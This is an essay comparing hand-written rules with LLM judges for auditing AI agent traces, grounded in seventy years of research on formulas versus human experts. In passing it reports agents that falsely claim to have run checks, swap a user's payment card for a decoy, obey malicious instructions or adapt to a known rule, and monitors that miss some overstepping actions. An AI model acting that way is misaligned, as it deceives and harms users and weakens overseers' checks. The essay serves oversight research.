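# Fixed rules versus model judges for auditing AI agent behavior

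## Agent traces, fixed rules and model judges

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools and using their results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write code, operate computers and answer customers. Each run leaves an ordered record of messages, tool calls and results, which engineers call a trace (or a transcript, or a trajectory). Auditing an agent means checking its trace, usually after the run, against stated requirements, for instance that the agent must ask before deleting a file.

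Either a fixed rule or a model judge can audit an agent's trace. A fixed rule is a condition that a person writes in advance and a computer runs as code, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. A model judge is a learned model, usually a large language model (LLM), that reads the trace and returns a verdict. Rules are exact and cost little to run, but they miss whatever their writers didn't foresee. Judges can apply requirements that nobody has managed to code, but they cost more and their verdicts can vary between readings of the same trace. Psychologists have debated a similar choice since the 1950s, between mechanical prediction (an explicit formula combines the information) and clinical prediction (an expert combines it in their head).

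### What an auditor has to work with

A complete trace contains the model's outputs, its reasoning, its tool calls and the results of those calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation.

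Many real traces contain less than that. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard still in development, makes recording the conversation optional. By default, a system records details such as which model ran and how many tokens it used. The messages and the developer's standing instructions are recorded only if someone turns this on, and the standard includes a warning that they may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry also defines fields for the arguments and result of each tool call. A fixed rule about order or amounts needs little else, but a model judge has much less evidence to assess without the messages.

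Traces can also be too long for a model judge to read at once. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to remove repeated messages from a public set of agent traces before judging, because many of the traces exceeded their LLM judges' context windows. A judge described as reading the whole trace often reads an edited version.

There may be evidence besides the trace. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for agents, collects three records of each run: the execution trace, the logs that outside services keep of the requests they receive, and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. The collectors run where the agent cannot observe them. The extra records are useful because the agent writes part of its own trace. For example, an agent can write "eligibility confirmed" without having checked, but an auditor can look in the eligibility service's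 log for the request.

How much the extra evidence adds depends on the kind of harm. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave the same LLM either the trace or read-only access to the environment the agent had left behind. On 127 real harms where both versions returned a verdict, both caught 66, only the version with the environment caught another 33, only the version with the trace caught another 10, and both missed 18. These proportions vary widely between test sets (95% against 23% in favour of the environment on browser tasks, a slight lead for the trace on desktop tasks), so they can't be assumed to hold in a new setting. The version with the trace can miss an agent replacing the user's payment card with a decoy, because in the trace this looks like saving a card. The version with the environment can miss an agent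 obeying a malicious instruction if the agent changes nothing there.

### The refund example

Suppose a support agent must confirm that an order is eligible before it issues a refund. The example comes from Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, who built a small simulated refund desk to test rules and judges on the same runs. The desk has seven tools and a written procedure. Here are two runs for a customer who is in fact owed the full €80:

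| Step | Proper run | Improper run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer | Looks up the customer |
| 2 | Looks up the order (€80) | Looks up the order (€80) |
| 3 | Reads the refund policy | Reads the refund policy |
| 4 | `check_eligibility`: eligible, up to €80 | No call |
| 5 | `issue_refund`, €80: success | `issue_refund`, €80: success |
| 6 | Tells the customer that €80 is on its way | Sends the same message |

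Nothing stopped the improper run, because the refund tool pays out without checking eligibility. Mohammadi notes that a real payment interface would do the same. No one lost money, since this customer was eligible. But the check is required because some customers are not, and an agent that skips it here may well skip it for them too.

A fixed rule for this requirement takes a few lines of code:

```
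confirmed = set()
for step in trace:
    if step.tool == "check_eligibility" and step.result.eligible:
        confirmed.add(step.order_id)
    if step.tool == "issue_refund" and step.order_id not in confirmed:
        flag(step)
```

The program reads the trace once, keeps a list of orders that have passed the check, and flags any refund on an order that is not yet on the list. It flags step 5 of the improper run and nothing in the proper one. It also catches an agent that checks eligibility only after issuing the refund, or that checks a different order. It has no access to the wording of the reply, so an agent that follows the procedure and then promises the customer a free replacement will pass.

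A model judge that reads the whole trace gets the same six steps as text. Mohammadi's prompt sets out the procedure in eight points, lists the possible kinds of fault, and asks the model to assess each step in order. It includes the reminder that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure." The model writes out its reasoning, then returns a verdict, the number of the first faulty step, the kind of fault and its confidence. A competent model should notice that step 4 is missing and might also notice the free replacement, but the set-up guarantees neither.

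A judge that sees the agent's final reply but not its steps cannot tell the two runs in the table apart. It receives the customer's request, the final reply, and an instruction not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a fault, all of which are identical for both runs. If it flags the improper run 40% of the time, it must also flag the proper run 40% of the time. A stronger model would not help, because nothing in the input shows which run was proper.

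The code also flags the refund call whether or not the payment goes through. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within a stated scope, likewise counts a tool call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the target returns an error. It does not count private reasoning that leads to no external action. Other definitions of a violation are possible, and a rule and a judge that use different ones will disagree for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

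### Varieties of rule and of judge

A rule can inspect the trace, as above, or it can inspect only the final state, which is called a state check. In the refund case, a state check would query the database, find a refund of €80 on the order, compare it with the expected amount, and pass both runs. State checks are a natural way to test whether a task got done. Anthropic's guide uses one in its refund example (ticket resolved, refund processed), alongside a list of required tool calls and an LLM that scores the agent's empathy.

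Some rules that inspect the trace are stricter than others. The *Evaluation* page in the documentation of any-agent, a Mozilla.ai software library, offers a short function that returns true if a given tool appears anywhere in the trace. If used to look for `check_eligibility`, it would pass an agent that paid first and checked afterwards. The function works as written, but it tests a weaker condition than the requirement, and a reader who sees only "eligibility check: passed" on a dashboard cannot tell.

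Model judges vary more widely. The oldest type in common use is the small classifier, trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the written policy and has to infer it from the labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. A prompted LLM takes the policy as part of its input, so its operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph. However, a prompted LLM takes more time and compute, and it is not always more accurate. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

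In an audit, a trained classifier belongs with the model judges, because nobody wrote down the condition it applies or can read that condition from the model. It can look like a fixed rule, since it is fast and may give the same output every time for the same input.

Some LLM judges get tools to search the trace or look things up instead of reading everything in one pass. Other approaches combine a model with fixed rules. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) consider requirements such as greeting the customer warmly before any further conversation. Code can check whether the greeting came first, but not whether it was warm. They therefore use a model only to label which simple facts hold at each step, and a formal rule over those facts determines the verdict.

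### Grading, auditing and blocking

People use rules and judges for three different jobs, and results from one job do not transfer automatically to the others.

Grading checks whether the agent accomplished its task. Auditing, as used here, checks whether it broke a requirement on the way. A grader would pass the improper refund run, but an auditor would flag it. An agent can also commit a violation while failing at its task. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave agents harmful requests with and without a library of innocuous how-to instructions. Fifty runs that were safe without the library included an unsafe action with it. In 24 of those, the agent never completed the harmful task, so a count of completed harms would have missed them. Ye and colleagues score safety separately, as a factor that multiplies the credit for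 everything else. If any of their forbidden-action rules matches a tool call or a service log, that factor drops to zero, and so does the whole score.

Monitoring means checking the agent while it is still working, and a monitor that can stop an action before it takes effect is a blocker. The eligibility rule would work as a blocker almost unchanged if it were placed in front of the refund tool. Other requirements are harder to check during a run. Alamdari and colleagues give the example that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. Halfway through a run, an unpaid invoice neither meets nor violates this requirement, so their framework allows a third value, "not yet decided". An auditor with the finished log rarely needs that value.

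Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already combines fixed rules with a model to block actions. Its "auto mode" decides on each action without asking the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through harmless actions such as reading a file. An LLM then decides whether to block the rest, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, because they might sway it toward a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in ordinary traffic and let through 17% of the 52 overstepping actions that employees had caught in real sessions. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample is so small.

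Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval of commands. In the test, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of the same ones. An auditor that misses one violation in nine may still be a large improvement on human approval.

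### Base rates and the cost of error

Four quantities describe how an auditor errs. The detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of proper runs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all runs that contain a violation, and it belongs to the agent and its work, not to the auditor. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are violations, and it follows from the other three:

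precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 traces, 100 of which contain a violation, a model judge catches more of the violations than a fixed rule does but also raises more false alarms.

| | Model judge | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Violations flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
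| Proper runs flagged, of 9,900 | 495 | about 10 |
| Precision | 15% | 86% |

The judge's 5% false-alarm rate applies to the 9,900 sound runs, while its 90% detection rate applies to only the 100 faulty ones, so about 17 in every 20 of its flags are mistaken. On a test set where three quarters of the traces contain faults, as in Mohammadi's, the same judge's precision would be 98%. Precision on a test set therefore means little until someone recalculates it for the fault rate in real use.

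That recalculation needs a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which small samples do not provide. Mohammadi's better whole-trace judge raised no false alarms on 100 proper runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

The rule in the table is still not necessarily the better auditor, because it misses 40 violations and the judge misses 10. To catch the extra 30, somebody has to review about 515 more flagged traces, or roughly 17 for each additional violation, assuming the reviewer gets every one right. That extra work is probably not worthwhile for refunds that the shop would mostly have approved anyway, but it is well worthwhile for leaks of customer records. The acceptable error rate also depends on whether the judge is blocking actions or auditing them. If one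 action in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode's early error rates would make about 49 of every 50 blocks mistaken. This might still be acceptable, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block, whereas a mistaken accusation in an audit report does considerably more harm.

The rates also depend on the requirement. A trace records the order of two tool calls, so a rule can check it correctly almost every time, but a few lines of code can't determine whether a reply explained a restocking fee fairly to a customer. A single ranking of rules and judges would hide these differences. An organisation has to choose an auditor for each requirement, taking into account the consequences of its errors.

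## Formulas against human experts: seventy years of comparisons

Suppose a parole board wants to use a prisoner's record, test scores and interview notes to predict whether he will reoffend. The board can discuss the file and reach a view, or a clerk can put the same facts through a formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked which method is right more often in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and researchers have since published well over a hundred comparisons. Formulas were usually at least as accurate as the experts, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small share of studies. The formulas' average advantage is modest, though, and it mostly disappears in medical diagnosis.

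### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl's question is only about how to combine facts. Either method can use any kind of fact. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", and a psychiatrist can interpret a page of test scores by intuition. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same information about the same cases and checks each method's predictions against what later happened.

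Dawes, Faust and Meehl made the case for formulas in *Science* in 1989 and returned to these ground rules in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993). Besides equal information, the rules require that researchers not score a formula on the cases used to fit it. A formula with adjustable weights will partly fit chance patterns in its sample, so it will look more accurate there than elsewhere. Researchers avoid this by testing on new cases, or by giving every factor the same weight, which leaves no weights to fit.

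The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable in the opinion of experts, giving each fact equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for every man.

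Burgess's count is close to a rule an engineer might write for an agent's trace, since it was based on opinion about what matters and involved no statistical fitting. Many formulas in later studies were more sophisticated. Grove and Meehl count as mechanical any procedure that gives exactly reproducible predictions, from a single cut-off on one test to pattern-recognition software. A trained classifier, which is a kind of model judge, would also qualify. The comparison of formulas with experts therefore doesn't correspond exactly to the comparison of fixed rules with model judges.

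### The main syntheses

Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954, and in all of them the formula was at least as accurate as the experts (he had scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated). In 1996 Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies of health and human behavior. They counted a study as a tie if the difference was smaller than that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the eight studies had no obvious feature in common. Their definition of a tie was broad, though, so an expert who was right 50% of the time would have tied with a formula that was right 59% of the time.

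The full report of that meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), came four years later and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The 1996 tally matches the figures most favorable to formulas in both ranges. At the other end of both ranges, formulas still won twice as often as clinicians, but clinicians won roughly one study in six, which is hard to reconcile with Grove and Meehl's description of the literature as "almost 100% consistent".

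Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners, drawing 92 effect sizes from 67 studies. In the most stringent subset, with 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. According to a Palo Alto University summary, the advantage was 17% for predictions of violent or criminal behavior. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reviews would be.

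The main source on hiring and university admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which combines 25 samples from 17 studies. It scores predictions by validity, their correlation with outcomes, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
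| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Job advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

Both formula columns allow for overfitting. The first estimates how well a formula would predict outcomes if its weights were refined on plenty of data. The second is stricter and estimates how well the weights from the original sample would work for new applicants. On the stricter estimate, the formula's lead disappears for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades. It remains large for job performance, where Kuncel and colleagues describe a correlation of .44, against .28 for experts, as an improvement of more than 50%. Even a correlation of .44 leaves about four fifths of the variation in job performance unexplained, so the formula's predictions were still wrong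 for many people.

Much of the older evidence is weak. In 2021, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews on predicting violence and other offending. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological problems. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for expert predictions. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), the group's preregistered meta-analysis of direct comparisons, covers 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments. Risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment, even after the researchers allowed for risk of bias. The main finding therefore seems to hold in a more rigorous test, at least for offending.

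### Why medical diagnosis looks different

Doctors do better than most other experts in these comparisons. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a statistical rule and doctors' judgment. They counted missed diagnoses separately from false alarms:

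- In 36 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases. In nine of these the rule raised fewer false alarms.
- In eight the rule missed more.
- In two the rule missed fewer, but it raised more false alarms.

No rule in any comparison both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than the doctors did. Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences come from where each method sets its threshold for calling a patient ill. In one of their studies, of 607 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, the doctors detected 54% of the clots and correctly cleared 76% of the patients without one. A standard scoring rule detected 79% and cleared 57% with one cut-off, and detected 59% and cleared 78% with another. The choice of cut-off determined whether the rule looked much more sensitive than the doctors or about as sensitive.

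This evidence is also open to doubt. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors were assessing patients in studies with structured data collection, which may have improved their judgment by drawing their attention to the facts the rule uses. But researchers often worked out the rule's score afterwards and may already have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

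For auditing, I think the point about thresholds matters more than the tally. A team that compares a rule with a judge at only one threshold each may mostly be measuring how cautious those thresholds are.

### Experts collect facts well and combine them less well

The most important finding for audits is that experts can notice the right things but make poor use of them when reaching an overall verdict. In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' nine feature ratings did predict survival, modestly but significantly. Dawes and colleagues conclude that the ratings contained useful information that only the formula captured.

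A 1941 study by Wittman supports the same point with much more subjective data. She wanted to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale had 30 items, some of them highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. She used her judgment to weight the items, based on the importance earlier studies had given each one. According to the figures Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale placed about 81% of the 343 patients in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff at their conference.

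Extra information does not reliably make up for the loss. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counselors predicted students' first-year grades after reading test results, personality scores and an eight-page form, and then interviewing each student. A formula with two inputs, an aptitude score and the high school record, was about as accurate for women and significantly more accurate for men. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. Kuncel and colleagues therefore recommend that experts spend their time gathering information about candidates and leave the combining to a formula. (The usual explanation is that people weight the same facts differently from one case to the next, which the next section takes up.)

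An auditor could divide the work in a similar way. A reviewer would answer separate questions about a trace, such as whether the agent disclosed a fee and whether it answered what the customer asked, and a rule would turn the answers into a verdict. Alamdari and colleagues' design has this structure, with a model labeling simple facts and a formal rule deciding. The studies of experts support this division mainly when a verdict depends on several uncertain signs. They are much less relevant to a requirement like the eligibility check before a refund, where a single recorded fact settles the matter. Whether an LLM loses information the way a clinician does is a separate empirical question.

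### When experts may adjust the formula

Grove and Meehl reject the view of many practitioners that using both methods removes the need to choose, because the methods often give different predictions for the same person. If a formula predicts that Jones will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit or reject him. A mixed system needs a way to settle such cases.

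Dawes and colleagues report that experts who could see a formula's output and revise it did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where researchers had tried this. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people had to pick which of several baseball players had won a most-valuable-player award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player from the highest-placed team had won 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. People who knew baseball well and people who didn't both averaged fewer, and those who knew it well did worse, apparently because they set the rule aside more often. Goldberg had similarly found in 1968 that when experts were given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality-test profiles, their judgments were less valid than the rule.

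I don't think two or three settings can justify a general ban on overrides, and Dawes and colleagues regret how few there are. The participants also had little relevant information that the rule lacked. The case for overrides is stronger in business forecasting, because managers often know things that aren't in a model's data. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) concluded that forecasts in that field should be "50% model and 50% manager". But an average with fixed weights is still a formula, with the manager's forecast as an input. It uses the manager's knowledge without letting the manager decide in each case how much weight to give the model.

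A formula can also screen cases first and leave the rest to experts. Dawes found a cut-off on grades and test scores that would have removed 55% of the applicants a University of Oregon graduate admissions committee rejected, and none of those it accepted. To test the cut-off on the next year's applicants, he told his colleagues that it was in force but secretly passed them some applicants below it who seemed to have special strengths. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. The experiment shows that the cut-off saved work without changing the committee's decisions, but not that those decisions were good.

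Prison and probation staff still commonly override offenders' risk scores. *Betting Against the Odds* (2021) calls the ability to do so important but "largely understudied". Kuncel and colleagues suggest allowing experts to make only limited adjustments and requiring them to record their reasons for each one. An audit team could do the same when a reviewer overturns a rule's flag. After a few hundred cases, the team would know whether its own reviewers' overrides were usually right, which is more useful than inferring this from results in baseball.

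### Objections to the comparisons

A poor choice of clinicians probably doesn't explain the results of these comparisons. The judges in Grove and Meehl's 136 studies ranged from novices to people with many years of experience, and from people with a high school education to medical specialists. Neither experience nor training made much difference to how they fared against the formula. In one study of violence on a psychiatric ward, trained clinicians and high school students made the same predictions. An individual expert could still be exceptional, but Grove and Meehl think anyone who claims this should produce a track record.

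In most of the comparisons, the experts and the formula had unequal information, and the experts nearly always had more. Grove and Meehl found no study in which the formula had more data than the clinician. This makes the formulas' wins more impressive and the clinicians' wins hard to interpret. In a 1989 study, for example, a critical-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, and may have noticed something the system did not include. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors at predicting survival in intensive care.

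Comparisons of rules and judges on agent traces have the same problem. If a rule receives only the tool calls and a judge also reads the messages, the judge may do better only because the messages contain useful information. A fair test would also give the rule some facts coded from the messages.

**The broken leg.** Meehl himself raised the objection that an expert may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Obviously we should ignore the formula. Each such fact is too rare to be worth including in a formula, but there are so many different ones that together they might affect a lot of cases. So perhaps experts should overrule a formula whenever they learn of a fact like this.

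Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Take 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and suppose the expert and the formula agree on 800 and are both right on 600 of those. They disagree on the other 200, so exactly one is right each time. If the expert is right in 120 of those and the formula in 80, the expert scores 720 overall and the formula 680. An expert who is right in most of the disagreements must therefore be more accurate overall. Since the studies hardly ever find that experts are more accurate, Grove and Meehl conclude that experts tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula.

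This seems right to me as far as it goes, but "tend to be wrong" is too strong for the 64 studies that ended in a tie. In those studies, the experts' departures from the formula must have been right about as often as they were wrong. Grove and Meehl also concede that an expert may differ from the formula through inconsistency, without having noticed anything special. Experts might be good at spotting real broken legs and still lose overall because their careless disagreements outnumber the good ones. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They tentatively advised overruling a formula only in very clear cases.

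The original example is so clear because anyone can verify the cast and everyone agrees on what it does to a person's plans. Some facts in an audit share these two properties, unlike hunches about a parolee's character. Suppose the refund rule flags a run for lacking an eligibility check, but the eligibility service's log contains a successful check of the same order from an earlier session. A reviewer who clears that run is relying on evidence much more like a hip cast than like a hunch about what the agent intended. Somebody can then add the exception to the rule, as Dawes and colleagues recommend for any fact that clinicians think a formula has missed.

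**Publication bias.** Journals might have preferred studies in which formulas won. Grove and Meehl included only published work, and they dropped studies that reported "no significant difference" without giving the accuracy of each method. Dropping those studies probably removed some ties, so the true share of ties may be higher than in their tally. It is less likely that many wins for clinicians went unpublished, because Meehl's book made clinicians anxious and set off a rush of new comparisons, and many clinicians would have welcomed a clear win. Kuncel and colleagues searched for dissertations and obtained three unpublished samples, all three of which favoured the formula. They acknowledge that other missing studies could matter, but they don't estimate the effect.

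**Convenient outcomes.** Formulas have done well even when the outcome was itself a human judgment. Kuncel and colleagues' job-performance results rest largely on supervisors' ratings. In Wittman's study, hospital staff assessed how the patients had responded, which if anything should have helped the psychiatrists. Still, there is some reason to suspect that researchers chose outcomes that suit formulas, such as grades, which earlier grades predict. The formula's lead almost disappears for academic outcomes other than grades, and the only one of Kuncel and colleagues' 25 samples in which experts had the higher correlation (.74 against .54, among 38 graduate students) used such an outcome.

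A harder problem is that some outcomes never become known. In a 1982 study of parole in Pennsylvania, interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to how parolees behaved in the following year (the largest correlation was .06), while a formula using three facts from the record had a correlation of .22. But the board had released only 84.7% of the prisoners it considered. The interviewers may have been good at identifying the prisoners who should not be released, but nobody could observe what those prisoners would have done. Dawes and colleagues fairly regard this possibility as speculation without data, but the data could not exist. When a monitor blocks an agent's action, nobody can observe what that action would have done either.

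### What the studies leave out

Nearly all of these studies concern uncertain facts about people, usually their future behavior or their health, and a later event or test shows which judgment was right. An auditor reading a trace checks whether an agent has already broken a requirement. Some requirements, such as the order of two tool calls, can be checked directly in the trace. Others, such as the fairness of an explanation, may have no standard except the opinion of more people, in which case "accuracy" means agreement with them. The formula studies are a poor guide to either extreme and apply best to requirements in between, where several imperfect signs point to a violation that someone can eventually confirm.

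Grove and Meehl also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment on hard cases while the formula had to predict every one. This exclusion was necessary for fairness, but real reviewers can often pass a doubtful case to someone else, and the tally doesn't measure how well they would do if they used that option wisely.

The comparisons also don't show how people respond to a formula once they know it, because the researchers score both methods on a fixed set of cases. Kuncel and colleagues mention that law school applicants who knew their chances of admission changed where they applied, which changed the mix of applicants at each school. An agent trained against a known rule could adapt much more thoroughly than those applicants did.

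A formula can be more accurate than an expert and still be useless in practice, especially when the outcome is rare. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (2021) cites a synthesis of 17 statistical models for predicting suicide. The models classified people accurately overall, but their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". Because suicide is rare, most of the warnings are false, as in the hypothetical audit of 10,000 traces.

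## Why formulas win, and the conditions they need

Formulas matched or beat experts in most comparisons for two main reasons. First, when success means being right on average, the best prediction for a group of similar cases depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, which a statistical formula estimates. Second, a formula, unlike a person, weighs the same facts the same way every time. Both reasons depend on conditions that only some audits of agent traces meet, and both apply only partly to a rule that an engineer writes by hand without fitting it to data.

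### Why a statistical rule is hard to beat

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that statistical rules beat intuition "almost by definition" under the conditions Meehl set. The question must have only a few possible answers, the data must be machine-readable, and the evaluator must score predictions by their average success over many cases.

Suppose an auditor knows only two facts about each refund run: whether the amount exceeded €200, and whether the customer had received a refund before. These facts sort the traces into four groups. A method that uses nothing else can't tell two traces in the same group apart, so it must make the same prediction, p, for both. Let q be the share of traces in the group that contain a violation. Let S(p, y) be the score for predicting p when the truth is y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a proper run. The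 group's average score is then

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

Once the evaluator has chosen the scoring function, the best prediction p depends only on q. With squared error, for example, it is q itself. The overall score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, so a rule that makes the best prediction in every group gets the best possible overall score. An expert who knows the same two facts can equal this rule but can't beat it.

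In practice nobody knows q for future cases, so a statistician estimates it from past ones. This works only if the new cases resemble the past ones, though Recht points out that an expert has the same problem. There must also be enough past cases. Ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 groups and twenty create more than a million, most of which would be empty. A weighted sum avoids this problem by assuming that each fact changes the risk by a similar amount whatever the other facts are, so every past case helps estimate every weight.

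This problem is worst for whole traces, because hardly any two are identical, so each would form its own group. Recht's argument therefore applies only after someone has reduced the trace to a short list of facts, and it favors whichever method comes closest to the true frequencies for that list. It doesn't show that a formula should beat an LLM at reading traces. An LLM that always returned the same verdict on the same trace would itself be a mechanical rule in Meehl's sense.

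Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" because choosing to score by averages already determines which kind of method will win. Meehl was open about this. When an expert insisted that a case was different, as with the broken leg, he proposed counting how often the expert was right when saying so. Averages are a sensible standard for a company that audits 10,000 runs, but less obviously so for a developer whose agent is accused of misbehaving in a single run. Recht notes that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

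### How likely a violation must be before flagging it

The same expression gives the point at which an auditor should flag a trace, if the score is a cost. Say that flagging a proper run costs c_FA, missing a violation costs c_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. In a group where the probability of a violation is q, flagging costs (1 − q) × c_FA per trace on average, and not flagging costs q × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

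q × c_miss > (1 − q) × c_FA

which rearranges to

q > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the auditor should flag any run that is more likely than not to be a violation. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the auditor should flag any run with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being a violation, including one that is 97% likely to be proper.

In the earlier hypothetical audit of 10,000 traces, about 15% of the model judge's flags were real violations. By this formula, reviewing them is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The fixed rule's flags, at 86% precision, are worth reviewing even if a miss is only a fifth as bad as a false alarm. Auditors only need to say roughly how many wasted reviews they would accept to catch one violation; they don't need to put a price on it in euros.

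The threshold is valid only if the probabilities match real frequencies. If a model judge reported a 2% risk for traces of which 10% contain violations, a team that applied the formula to the reported number would miss many traces it should have flagged. The team can check for this mismatch by grouping past traces by reported risk and counting the confirmed violations in each group.

### The lens model equation

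Recht's argument explains why an expert can't beat the best rule on the same facts, but not why experts so often fall short of quite crude ones. Psychologists have studied this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It treats the truth and the judge's verdict as two separate functions of the same facts, or cues. A researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the truth and another to the judge's verdicts, then compares them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, uses this form of the equation:

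r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth | ? |
| Re | Predictability: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.7 |
| Rs | Consistency: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's verdicts | 0.75 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the two weighted sums | 0.9 |
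| C | Extra knowledge: the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0 |

The judge in the example has nearly the right weights and no knowledge beyond the weighted cues, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.47. The weighted sum that best imitates the judge's verdicts has the same weights but applies them identically every time. Rs therefore becomes 1, the second half of the equation drops out, and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The imitation is more accurate than the judge even though it was fitted without any information about which verdicts were right. A formula fitted to the correct answers would reach 0.70.

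Extra knowledge could make up the judge's shortfall. With these values, the two square roots multiply to 0.47, so the judge gains 0.47 × C. C would have to be about 0.33 to make up the missing 0.16, and about 0.48 to match the formula fitted to the truth.

Most real judges have much less than that. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was .55, against .64 for the weighted sums that imitated them. Their average C was only .05, and putting the other averages into the equation gives a break-even point of about .35. The gap is narrower for experts, whose average C was .17, against a break-even point of about .23 by the same rough calculation. Experts seemed to know things that the formulas left out, but on average not quite enough to make up for their inconsistency.

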